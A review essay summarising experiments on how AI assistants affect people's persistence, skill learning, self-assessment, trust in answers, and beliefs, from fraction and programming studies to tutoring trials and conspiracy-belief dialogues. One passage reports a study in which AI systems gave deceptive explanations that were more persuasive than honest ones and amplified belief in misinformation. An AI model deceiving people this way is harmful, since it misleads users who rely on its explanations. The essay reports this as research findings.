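*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half could use GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a side panel for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right number immediately. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and knew that their pay did not depend on right answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

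The researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people. They then ran a reading comprehension version, in which 201 people read pairs of short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text. The table gives the average share of the last three problems that each group solved or skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
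|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In standard deviations, the people who had lost the assistant solved fewer problems by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42.

The first version probably exaggerates the gap. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. As a result, the researchers dropped only 6 of the 191 people with the assistant and 43 of the 163 without it, which left the comparison group with more capable people.

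Liu and colleagues noticed this and fixed it in the improved version, where everyone did three easy problems before any assistant appeared. This time they excluded about 12% of each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The improved version gives the better estimate of the effect on solving fraction problems. In the reading experiment, the groups clearly differed in how often they skipped, though the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

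Some of the difference in persistence may also come from the instructions. In the improved fraction experiment and the reading experiment, the researchers encouraged only the group without the assistant to take their time, and in the fraction experiment they also encouraged that group to use pen and paper.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterward, so these experiments cannot show whether the difference would have lasted even a few hours. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was also identical to an earlier one, which gave an advantage to anyone who had solved it by hand.

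### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the improved fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they mainly got answers from it, while 27% said they asked for hints or clarification and 12% said they didn't use it. On the final problems, the people who asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for those who never had an assistant. The people who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints.

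The practice account predicts this, since a person who asks for a hint still does the sum. But people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints. Those who did may have been more interested in understanding fractions or more patient, and might have persisted with the last problems whatever the assistant had given them. The three groups scored about equally on the three easy, one-step problems at the start, which makes a large difference in basic skill less likely, but problems that short are a poor test of patience.

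Such comparisons can mislead because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than people who had no assistant. Both groups had done the practice problems by themselves, so the difference must come mainly from the kind of person who turns down help, or from chance, since only 37 people ignored the assistant. The kind of person who asks for hints could likewise account for an 11-point advantage.

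In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. People requested help more often when it was cheaper, and those who requested it did worse after it was gone. This study has a similar limit, because its opening test accounts for differences in starting skill but not in how much people wanted to learn.

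### Two versions of ChatGPT in a Turkish school

To find out whether hints make the difference, researchers need to decide in advance which students get them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a plain version of ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version instructed to protect their learning, and some with neither.

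Students with the plain version did 48% better than the comparison group on the practice problems, and students with the tutoring version did 127% better. On a later test without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users only matched the students who had practised on their own.

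The tutoring version had a very large effect *with* the tool and almost no effect *of* it, in the terms Salomon and his colleagues used. The trial also tests prediction 4, that how people use an assistant matters more than whether they have access to one. On the unaided test, students who had received hints scored much closer to students with no assistant than to students who could simply ask for answers, which is consistent with the prediction.

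Help from a language model can teach people more than no help at all. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an older experiment with 274 people, found that learners given mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. The help consisted of hints and worked solutions, much like those in a textbook. An assistant that would hold back a student with good lessons may therefore still help a student who has no teacher to ask.

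### Learning to program with an assistant

Most people have already met fractions and school mathematics, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how programmers learn something new. They randomly assigned 52 people to learn Trio, a little-known set of tools for writing Python programs that do several things at once, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write complete solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

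The people who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without the assistant did not. Some users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People working alone had run into more errors and had to fix them, which gave them practice at this skill. People also need this skill to check AI-written code.

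Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns. Four people had it write all the code, and they finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others kept asking it to check or repair their code, and they were the slowest and scored lowest, averaging 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. Two people had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code, and they averaged 86%. The groups are too small to establish which pattern is best, and the programmers chose their own patterns, as Liu's participants did.

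More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs Tamkin, describes them as mostly junior. People without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, so programming experience did not seem to protect people when the material was new. The assistant was GPT-4o, which is now old, and programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because the user no longer has to think about what to ask.

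It is hard to keep participants in these studies from using AI when they are told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first early trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Some people also used it on the quiz, which could distort the result in either direction. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings.

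### When to consult the assistant, and what to say to it

An assistant might do less harm to people who have already thought about a problem. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company had polluted the city's water and was offering to help deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision. The assistant was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

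The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had the assistant from the start did best, averaging 3.8 points with early access and 3.5 with constant access. People without it averaged 2.8, and those who got it late averaged 1.9. With 30 minutes, people who had it from the start did worst, averaging 4.5 with early access and 4.7 with constant access, while people with late access or none averaged 5.8.

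The overall reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but among people given 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores clearly differed. The claim that early access harms the essays of people with enough time is therefore still tentative. The memory results are firmer. Among people given 30 minutes, those with constant access to the assistant could later summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with about three for those without it.

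The early group lost the assistant after 10 of the 30 minutes. It then had 20 minutes to work alone, as long as the late group had before getting the assistant, yet its essays were hardly better than those that people wrote in 10 minutes. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the assistant's first answers limited what people went on to consider. Essays written with late access also balanced arguments for and against the offer better than essays written with no access. Some people who had argued only one side used the assistant to find points for the other.

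What people say to an assistant may also affect how well they reason alone afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who played board games with an assistant that knew the best next move, and then played similar positions alone. In Connect Four, people who did well alone had more often told the assistant what they were thinking. Li and colleagues then tested the same idea with 111 people playing Othello. Those who thought aloud more tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the next move more often tended to play worse (−0.22).

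Asking for moves helped while the assistant was there. One player typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation. That player narrowly won with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another player never asked for a move and lost badly with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. This second player still described the assistant as unhelpful.

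Thinking aloud may only be a sign that someone is paying attention to the game. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the people who did it had been better players to begin with. But their measures of starting skill barely predicted how well people played even without AI, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They did not instruct anyone to think aloud, and a trial that did would be cheap to run.

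The results of Li and colleagues' Othello study also differ from those of Liu's experiments. When playing alone, people who had used the assistant did no worse than 100 players who had never had one. They finished with an average of 0.25 more discs per game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The studies' designs may explain why their results differ. Liu's comparison group had practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems by the time of the test, whereas Li's had played a single position, so Li's assistant users had less practice to miss. Li and colleagues also told their assistant to act as a coach, required at least five messages, and admitted only people who could write a good prompt.

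In another randomised experiment, Reyes, an economist at Middlebury College, gave university students access to AI and found learning gains that persisted a week later. Their essays hardly changed while they had the AI, but those they wrote unaided the following week were better in style and relevance. The gains were larger among students who asked the AI to explain concepts than among those who had it generate text, whose essays improved only while they had it. Students with access spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, which seems to have been a worthwhile exchange for them.

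### Three tutoring trials that disagree

Trials in ordinary classes are closer to how students will use these programs, and three from 2026 reached different results.

- **Sierra Leone.** Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained most.
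- **Tennessee.** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor added. Students made small gains, much like those that Khan Academy produces without the tutor, and they seldom used it.
- **A university in the United States.** *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

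The Tennessee trial shows that offering students an AI tutor is not enough to raise average scores noticeably, but it is weak evidence of how a tutor affects the students who use it. If a tutor raised its users' scores by 0.26 standard deviations but only one student in ten used it, the class average would rise by 0.026 standard deviations, which a trial could hardly detect.

The contrast between Sierra Leone and the American university is harder to explain. A teacher led the sessions in Sierra Leone and could keep students working on the problem, while university students generally decide for themselves when to ask for help and how much to take. Bastani's plain and tutoring versions show how much the effects of those two kinds of use can differ. What students would do without the tutor matters too. A pupil with few other sources of help may gain from almost any explanation, but a student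 who would otherwise have worked through the problem set or gone to see the instructor has more to lose. The studies also measured different outcomes, a mathematics test in one and a final course grade in the other.

These explanations all fit the practice account, but nobody tested them, and the trials differ in too many ways to choose between the explanations. That would require a trial that varied the teacher's role within the same schools. Google was also reporting on its own product in Sierra Leone, so an independent repetition would be useful.

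### Brain recordings and surveys of critical thinking

The studies that produced the most alarming headlines are weaker evidence than these experiments. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded students' brain activity as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), students who wrote with AI showed less activity in networks associated with creativity and cognitive control, remembered less of what they had written, and felt less ownership of it.

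The brain recordings in "Your Brain on ChatGPT" support the claim that people offload mental work when they use an assistant. This is unsurprising, since someone who gives a ghostwriter a topic also does less mental work than someone who writes the essay, and will remember less of the text. But activity during a task does not measure how well a person can reason later, and Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. The phrase "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle implies lasting harm, and establishing that would take repeated tests of unaided reasoning.

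Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. Zhi and colleagues describe two such surveys. In Gerlich (2025), heavier users of AI tools reported weaker critical thinking. In Lee and colleagues (2025), office and professional workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. Reports of less effort do not always indicate worse judgement, because a worker who checks a dependable tool less often may be using it sensibly.

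Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. Students who were confident with computers and comfortable with risk were more prone to this, and experience with AI did not protect them. The researchers suggest that routine use weakens these habits of thought, which then leads to more use. But a single survey can't rule out that students who already disliked mental effort used AI more.

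When participants in Zhi's experiment rated their own critical thinking at the end, their ratings hardly varied with whether or when they had used the assistant, although their essays and memories did. If people can't detect the difference minutes after a task, their survey answers about their general habits are unlikely to be accurate. Surveys can still identify groups worth testing, and the students who are confident with computers are a good candidate because teachers might not think to worry about them.

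### Lost skill, lost effort or missed practice

People who did worse without the assistant may have become less able, stopped trying, or never learned what the other participants learned. No study here fully separates these explanations.

Liu's experiments come closest, because they recorded skips. A skipped problem counts as a wrong answer, so some of the gap in problems solved is just extra skipping. In the improved fraction experiment, the assistant's users solved 6 points fewer and skipped 3 points more. Even if they would have solved every one of those extra skipped problems, skipping would explain only half of the gap. Among the problems that people did attempt, the assistant's users got about 79% right and the others about 83%:

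share right among attempted problems = share solved ÷ (1 − share skipped)

In the first version, the figures were 71% and 83%, so the users who kept going also made more mistakes. That doesn't prove they were less able, since they may have been careless.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to pay a random half of the participants for each right answer on the final problems. If payment closed the gap between people who had used the assistant and those who had not, the assistant had mostly reduced its users' effort. If the gap stayed the same, those users had probably missed something that the others had learned.

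Missed practice best explains the programming result, because nobody in that experiment knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. It may explain much of the fractions result too. Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for answers did 11 points worse on the final problems than on the opening ones, while the comparison group did about equally well on both. But the opening problems all took one step, and two of the three final problems took more. The comparison group's scores may have held steady because it had practised longer problems, and the scores of those who asked for answers may have dropped without their having forgotten anything.

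Workplace studies that Shen and Tamkin review suggest that AI often improves people's work temporarily without teaching them the skill. In one, by Wu and colleagues, people wrote better posts and emails with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks done alone. In another, by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it, so the researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. Taking off an exoskeleton leaves a person no weaker than before, but an employer who has seen only a consultant's assisted work may think the consultant has learned data science.

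### Does the effect last for months?

Liu, Shen and Li tested their participants within minutes, while Reyes waited a week. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests taken weeks later. This is the best sign so far that a loss can last beyond the session, although it again concerns what students learned in the first place. The tutoring study in Sierra Leone lasted eight weeks, longer than most experiments, but the lessons were supervised, so it offers little evidence about people who use an assistant as they please.

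*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is not evidence that the effect on any one person stays constant over time, because short and long studies also differ in their students, subjects and tests.

Researchers have to use existing records to study change over years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing on the site stops people from using AI, so Yao linked its records to two international competitions that forbid AI and supervise contestants in person. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one is learning, and the supervised contests seem to admit those who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who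 use it to replace practice. But the programmers chose how to use AI, and the most determined ones may have chosen differently from the start. People who enter programming contests for years are also unusually keen to practise.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is slow to arrive. Companies can observe millions of people working with AI, but their records show what people produce, not what they learn. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small numbers of people. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. To find out, a company or school could ask a random sample of its regular users to do a familiar task without AI every few months. It could then compare their results with those of users randomly assigned to do part of their regular work without AI.

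## Can users tell how much they have understood and when to trust an answer?

If someone notices that she has grown rusty at a task because an assistant does it for her, she can practise more or check the assistant's work more carefully. To do that, she has to judge how much she understands and whether the assistant's answer is right. She can get one of these right and the other wrong. A patient may know that he can't follow the statistics in a reply about statins and still be right to believe it, while a student may follow every step of an explanation that is false.

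### How well people guess their own scores

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Everyone had a ChatGPT panel beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each problem. They solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 for a much larger group who took the same test without AI in an earlier study. But the ChatGPT users guessed, on average, that they had solved 16.50.

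People tend to overrate themselves on this test even without AI, so the researchers ran a second study that included a group who didn't use it. They also promised extra pay to anyone whose guess came close to their true score.

| Group | People | Problems solved (of 20) | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
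| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores by more than three problems but barely changed how much people overestimated their scores. The difference in overestimation between the two groups was 3.82 − 3.91, or −0.09 problems. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, treats this work as the central evidence that AI widens the gap between how well people do and how well they think they do. The second study doesn't support that claim, and the first seemed to only because its comparison group came from an experiment by other researchers.

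Without AI, people who score lowest usually overrate themselves by much more than people who score highest, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves the most, but the difference was smaller, probably because weak and strong reasoners were handing in many of the same answers.

People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this surprising in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, because he would have expected them to judge themselves more accurately. But the questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may well overrate their logic too.

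Prediction 2 is that people who work with an assistant will overrate what they know, meaning what they think they could do alone. The first study has some evidence on this. Before starting, people guessed that they would solve 11.64 of the problems without AI, and afterwards they guessed 11.61. Both guesses were probably too high, given how the earlier group had done, but people's guesses did not rise after about 40 minutes with ChatGPT.

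This differs from the web-search experiments, in which people overestimated their own knowledge afterwards. Perhaps having to consult ChatGPT about every problem made it obvious where the answers came from. Asking people separately about their scores with and without AI may also have reminded them of the difference. The result is some evidence against prediction 2 but doesn't refute it, because the researchers never tested these people without ChatGPT.

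### Whether people notice that they have learned little

Judging whether one has understood a subject is harder than guessing one's score, because nobody has defined in advance what there is to understand. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) studied this with 85 people, most of them undergraduates. Some used a chatbot that answered in full, as ordinary assistants do. Others used versions that asked them to explain the answer back, offered counterarguments, or gave hints. Each person spent 6 to 8 minutes on an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding and wrote an answer, which a researcher graded.

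Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their written answers earned only 1.90 points out of 3. People who had to explain the concept back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and earned 2.36. The paper compares the 4.65 with the ordinary chatbot users' grade on the coin puzzle, 1.40 out of 4, which makes the gap look larger. The differences between the four groups' grades on the concept could be due to chance, but their puzzle grades differed clearly, and users of the hints version scored well above users of the ordinary chatbot. Everyone in the experiment studied with AI, so it can't show whether people would have rated their understanding lower after using a textbook.

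Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning about a topic from a language model's summary with learning about it from ordinary web search. Their seven experiments, with 10,462 people, are described in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). They argue that searchers learn more deeply, even from the same core facts, because they have to find the sources and piece them together themselves.

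Participants also wrote advice on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found advice written after using AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to take it.

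The learners partly noticed this themselves. People who had read the summaries reported shallower knowledge than people who had searched, which suggests that they could tell something was missing. This fits the idea that people sense they have done less work but underestimate how much that matters when they have to explain the subject to someone else. It fits less well with the stronger idea that AI users cannot tell how little they have learned.

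Flat pay may have exaggerated the difference in depth. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants earned the same however good their advice was. Someone learning to care for a sick parent has more reason to keep reading after the summary. But *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another experiment with a similar result. People who did online research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort and went into their subject in less depth than people who used a search engine.

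### Why a finished answer can feel like understanding

People mostly discover gaps in their knowledge when they find something difficult. A student writing a proof might get stuck at the third line and realize she doesn't understand that step. If an assistant writes the proof, she can read all of it without getting stuck. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this as a loss of the difficulty signals that normally lead people to monitor their own thinking, and reports that novices are especially prone to it.

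Long before chatbots, Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork found that people became overconfident about material that felt fluent. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork also found that students confuse how easily they can recall something now with how firmly they have stored it in memory, so they choose comfortable study methods that don't work well. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Koriat and Bjork's work and infers that students may give high ratings to the features of an AI tutor that reduce learning, such as immediate answers and smooth conversation.

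This explanation fits people's judgments of their understanding better than their judgments of their scores. In Fernandes's second study, people who took the law school test without ChatGPT faced its full difficulty, yet they overestimated their scores as much as everyone else. People can tell from struggling with a problem that it is hard without realizing that their answer is wrong.

Explaining something in their own words gives people more specific feedback, because they get stuck on the part they don't understand. One of Eleftheriou's participants, whose chatbot required such explanations, scrolled back up to the original answer and later said, "I had to check just to be sure if I understood it right."

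### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Fernandes and colleagues also ran ChatGPT on the logic problems by itself 100 times, and it averaged 13.65. The people who used it averaged 12.98 and 13.31 in the two studies. They could overrule ChatGPT when they thought it was wrong, but on average they would have scored slightly higher by copying its answer every time. Aalto University reports that users rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the reply.

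Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer. ChatGPT made people more confident in general, including in their wrong answers, which they rated at 83 on a 100-point scale, compared with 73 in the group without AI. But their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without AI, where chance would give 50%.

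To know when to trust an answer, a reader needs some feature of it that goes along with accuracy. Readers seem to treat length as such a feature, but it didn't help them in an experiment Koch describes. Mark Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people explanations from language models, and longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. If an assistant gets 70% of questions right whether it writes two sentences or two paragraphs, a reader who finds two paragraphs more convincing will believe more of the true answers and more of the false ones.

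An AI's stated confidence can spread to the reader. In a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), also described by Koch, people grew surer of their own judgements when they worked with an AI that expressed more confidence, and they stayed surer after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on whether they were right weakened the effect but didn't remove it. This effect can mislead people when the more confident model is the less accurate one. Koch cites a test of fact-checking in several languages in which smaller, more accessible models expressed more confidence than larger ones and were right less often. People who can only use the cheaper models may therefore get the most misleading signals.

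Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people judged news headlines with the help of an AI. A wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it came alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. This may be because deceptive explanations aren't limited to the facts and can use whatever fits best. Neither distrust of AI nor a reflective style of thinking reliably protected people.

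Their participants were less convinced by explanations whose reasons did not logically support the verdict. But checking an explanation's logic does not show whether its premises are true, and an invented statistic can logically support a false conclusion.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, 2023) studied 249 people and found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little, and their results suffered. Koch describes another experiment in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much, even against their own interests. A general warning to be more sceptical would help people who trust AI too easily but harm those who already trust it too little.

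### A month of help with fake news

If people can't tell good answers from bad ones, an assistant might be able to teach them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, recruiting 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, two weeks apart. They analysed data from the 67 who finished and passed the attention checks.

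In each session, people first judged alone whether four news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and AI had generated the fakes. They then discussed each item for up to nine rounds with an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward, they judged the same four items again, then judged new items alone. Before the study, the researchers dropped the six of 55 items that the assistant got wrong, so participants had a more reliable adviser than anyone would have in ordinary life.

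People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the assistant, and they changed their minds in 81% of the conversations that began with a wrong judgement. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy fell with each session and was 15.3 points lower in the third than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake news for real news. They still recognised real items as well as before.

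The judgements from the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, since by then people had gone two weeks without the assistant. These scores fell by 6.8 points between the first session and the third, with a plausible range from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. The study therefore provides no evidence that a month of correct, well-argued help taught people to spot fakes, and only weak evidence that their ability declined between sessions.

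Even the 15.3-point drop may have other explanations. The unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, and by the third session people may have been tired of the exercise. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so they couldn't measure how much of the drop came from boredom. They acknowledge this and suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the result.

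According to the practice account, people did not learn because the assistant did the checking. One participant described this in the last session: "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process." A keyword count also found that people expressed agreement with the assistant more often as the weeks went by. Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of growing reliance, but it is also reasonable to agree more with an adviser that is nearly always right.

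It is harder to determine what participants thought they had learned. The researchers sorted them by their written comments and found 18 who began as sceptics and ended up crediting the AI with teaching them. One wrote at the end, "The AI taught me how to identify true information". The paper presents these people as feeling more skilled while getting worse, but the decline it reports is for the whole sample, not for those 18. The sorting was also loose, as the same participant's remarks appear as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

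### Whether people open the links

Few readers seem to open the source links that assistants provide. Pew Research Center, in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside it in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

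The 15% matters as much as the 1%, because it means that people usually left ordinary search results without opening any. AI summaries reduced a habit that was already weak. The figures may exaggerate the reduction, since Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, and people may be less likely to click after those questions anyway. Clicks also aren't always attempts to check an answer, since someone who opens a shop's website usually wants to buy something.

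Click figures also leave out what people see without clicking. A page of search results shows several headlines from named sites, so even someone who opens none of them may notice that two disagree. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* similarly points out that people who search have to choose keywords, open pages and compare them. This takes longer, but it gives them a basis for trust. An assistant does the comparing for them and gives them a single account.

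Providing links doesn't seem to get people back to reading the sources. Melumad and Yun gave people an AI summary along with live web links. In an article for general readers, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) reports that once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the original sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used Google.

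Over a longer period, assistants could also send people to websites they would never have found otherwise. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) note early signs that traditional search is declining, but they consider the effect on how people move around the web an open question.

### How accurate assistants are on news

Not checking is reasonable if the answers are nearly always right, but AI assistants' answers about news have not been. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as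 invented details or outdated information.

Broadcasters have an interest in the result of this comparison, and the models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. Newer assistants may still make the same kind of mistake, though. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, a cloud computing company, tested six models with web search on questions about news. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, the models were weakest at finding the relevant reports. If an assistant finds the wrong article but summarises it faithfully and links to it correctly, its answer will look just like a good one to anybody who doesn't open the link.

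In a BBC survey published alongside the broadcasters' study, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of the news, rising to almost half of those under 35. If people acted on this fairly cautious view, they would open more links than they do. But Fernandes's participants mostly accepted the first reply even with money at stake, so what people say about trust in a survey may be a poor guide to how they treat an actual answer.

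Some errors are hard to catch even for a reader who clicks through to the source. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* compared the abstracts of scientific papers with 4,300 summaries written by language models. The summaries were about twice as likely to state a general conclusion where the researchers had stated a limited one. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged men, for instance, a summary might read that the drug lowers blood pressure. A reader who follows the link will find the right paper, drug and result, and has to read closely to notice that the trial tested only middle-aged men.

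## How far can a conversation with an AI change what someone believes?

Someone who never checks an assistant's answer may still not believe it, especially if it contradicts something they feel sure of. Conspiracy theories seemed like the hardest case because many psychologists thought people hold them to meet a need, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group, so evidence would make little difference. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that nobody had given believers good enough evidence against their specific reasons for believing.

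### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

To test whether an AI can talk people out of a belief, researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated how confident they were that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100. With one group, the model then argued against the theory for three rounds, answering the reasons each person had given, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A comparison group talked to the model about firefighters, American medicine or whether cats are better than dogs. Both groups then rated their sentences again.

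In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. About 27% of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below 50, the point marked "uncertain", compared with 2% of the comparison group. Most people who discussed their theory therefore still leaned towards believing it, but less firmly.

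The differences in points are a better guide to how much people changed than the differences in standard deviations, which were 1.15 and 0.79. Those figures seem enormous for an eight-minute chat, partly because the researchers left out anyone who started below 50. This narrowed the spread of scores, so the same number of points came to more standard deviations.

When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, belief in the theory had not significantly recovered. The conversations therefore met two of the conditions for belief offloading, dependence and persistence. The evidence on action is weaker, because participants only said they would be more likely to ignore or unfollow accounts that promoted the theory.

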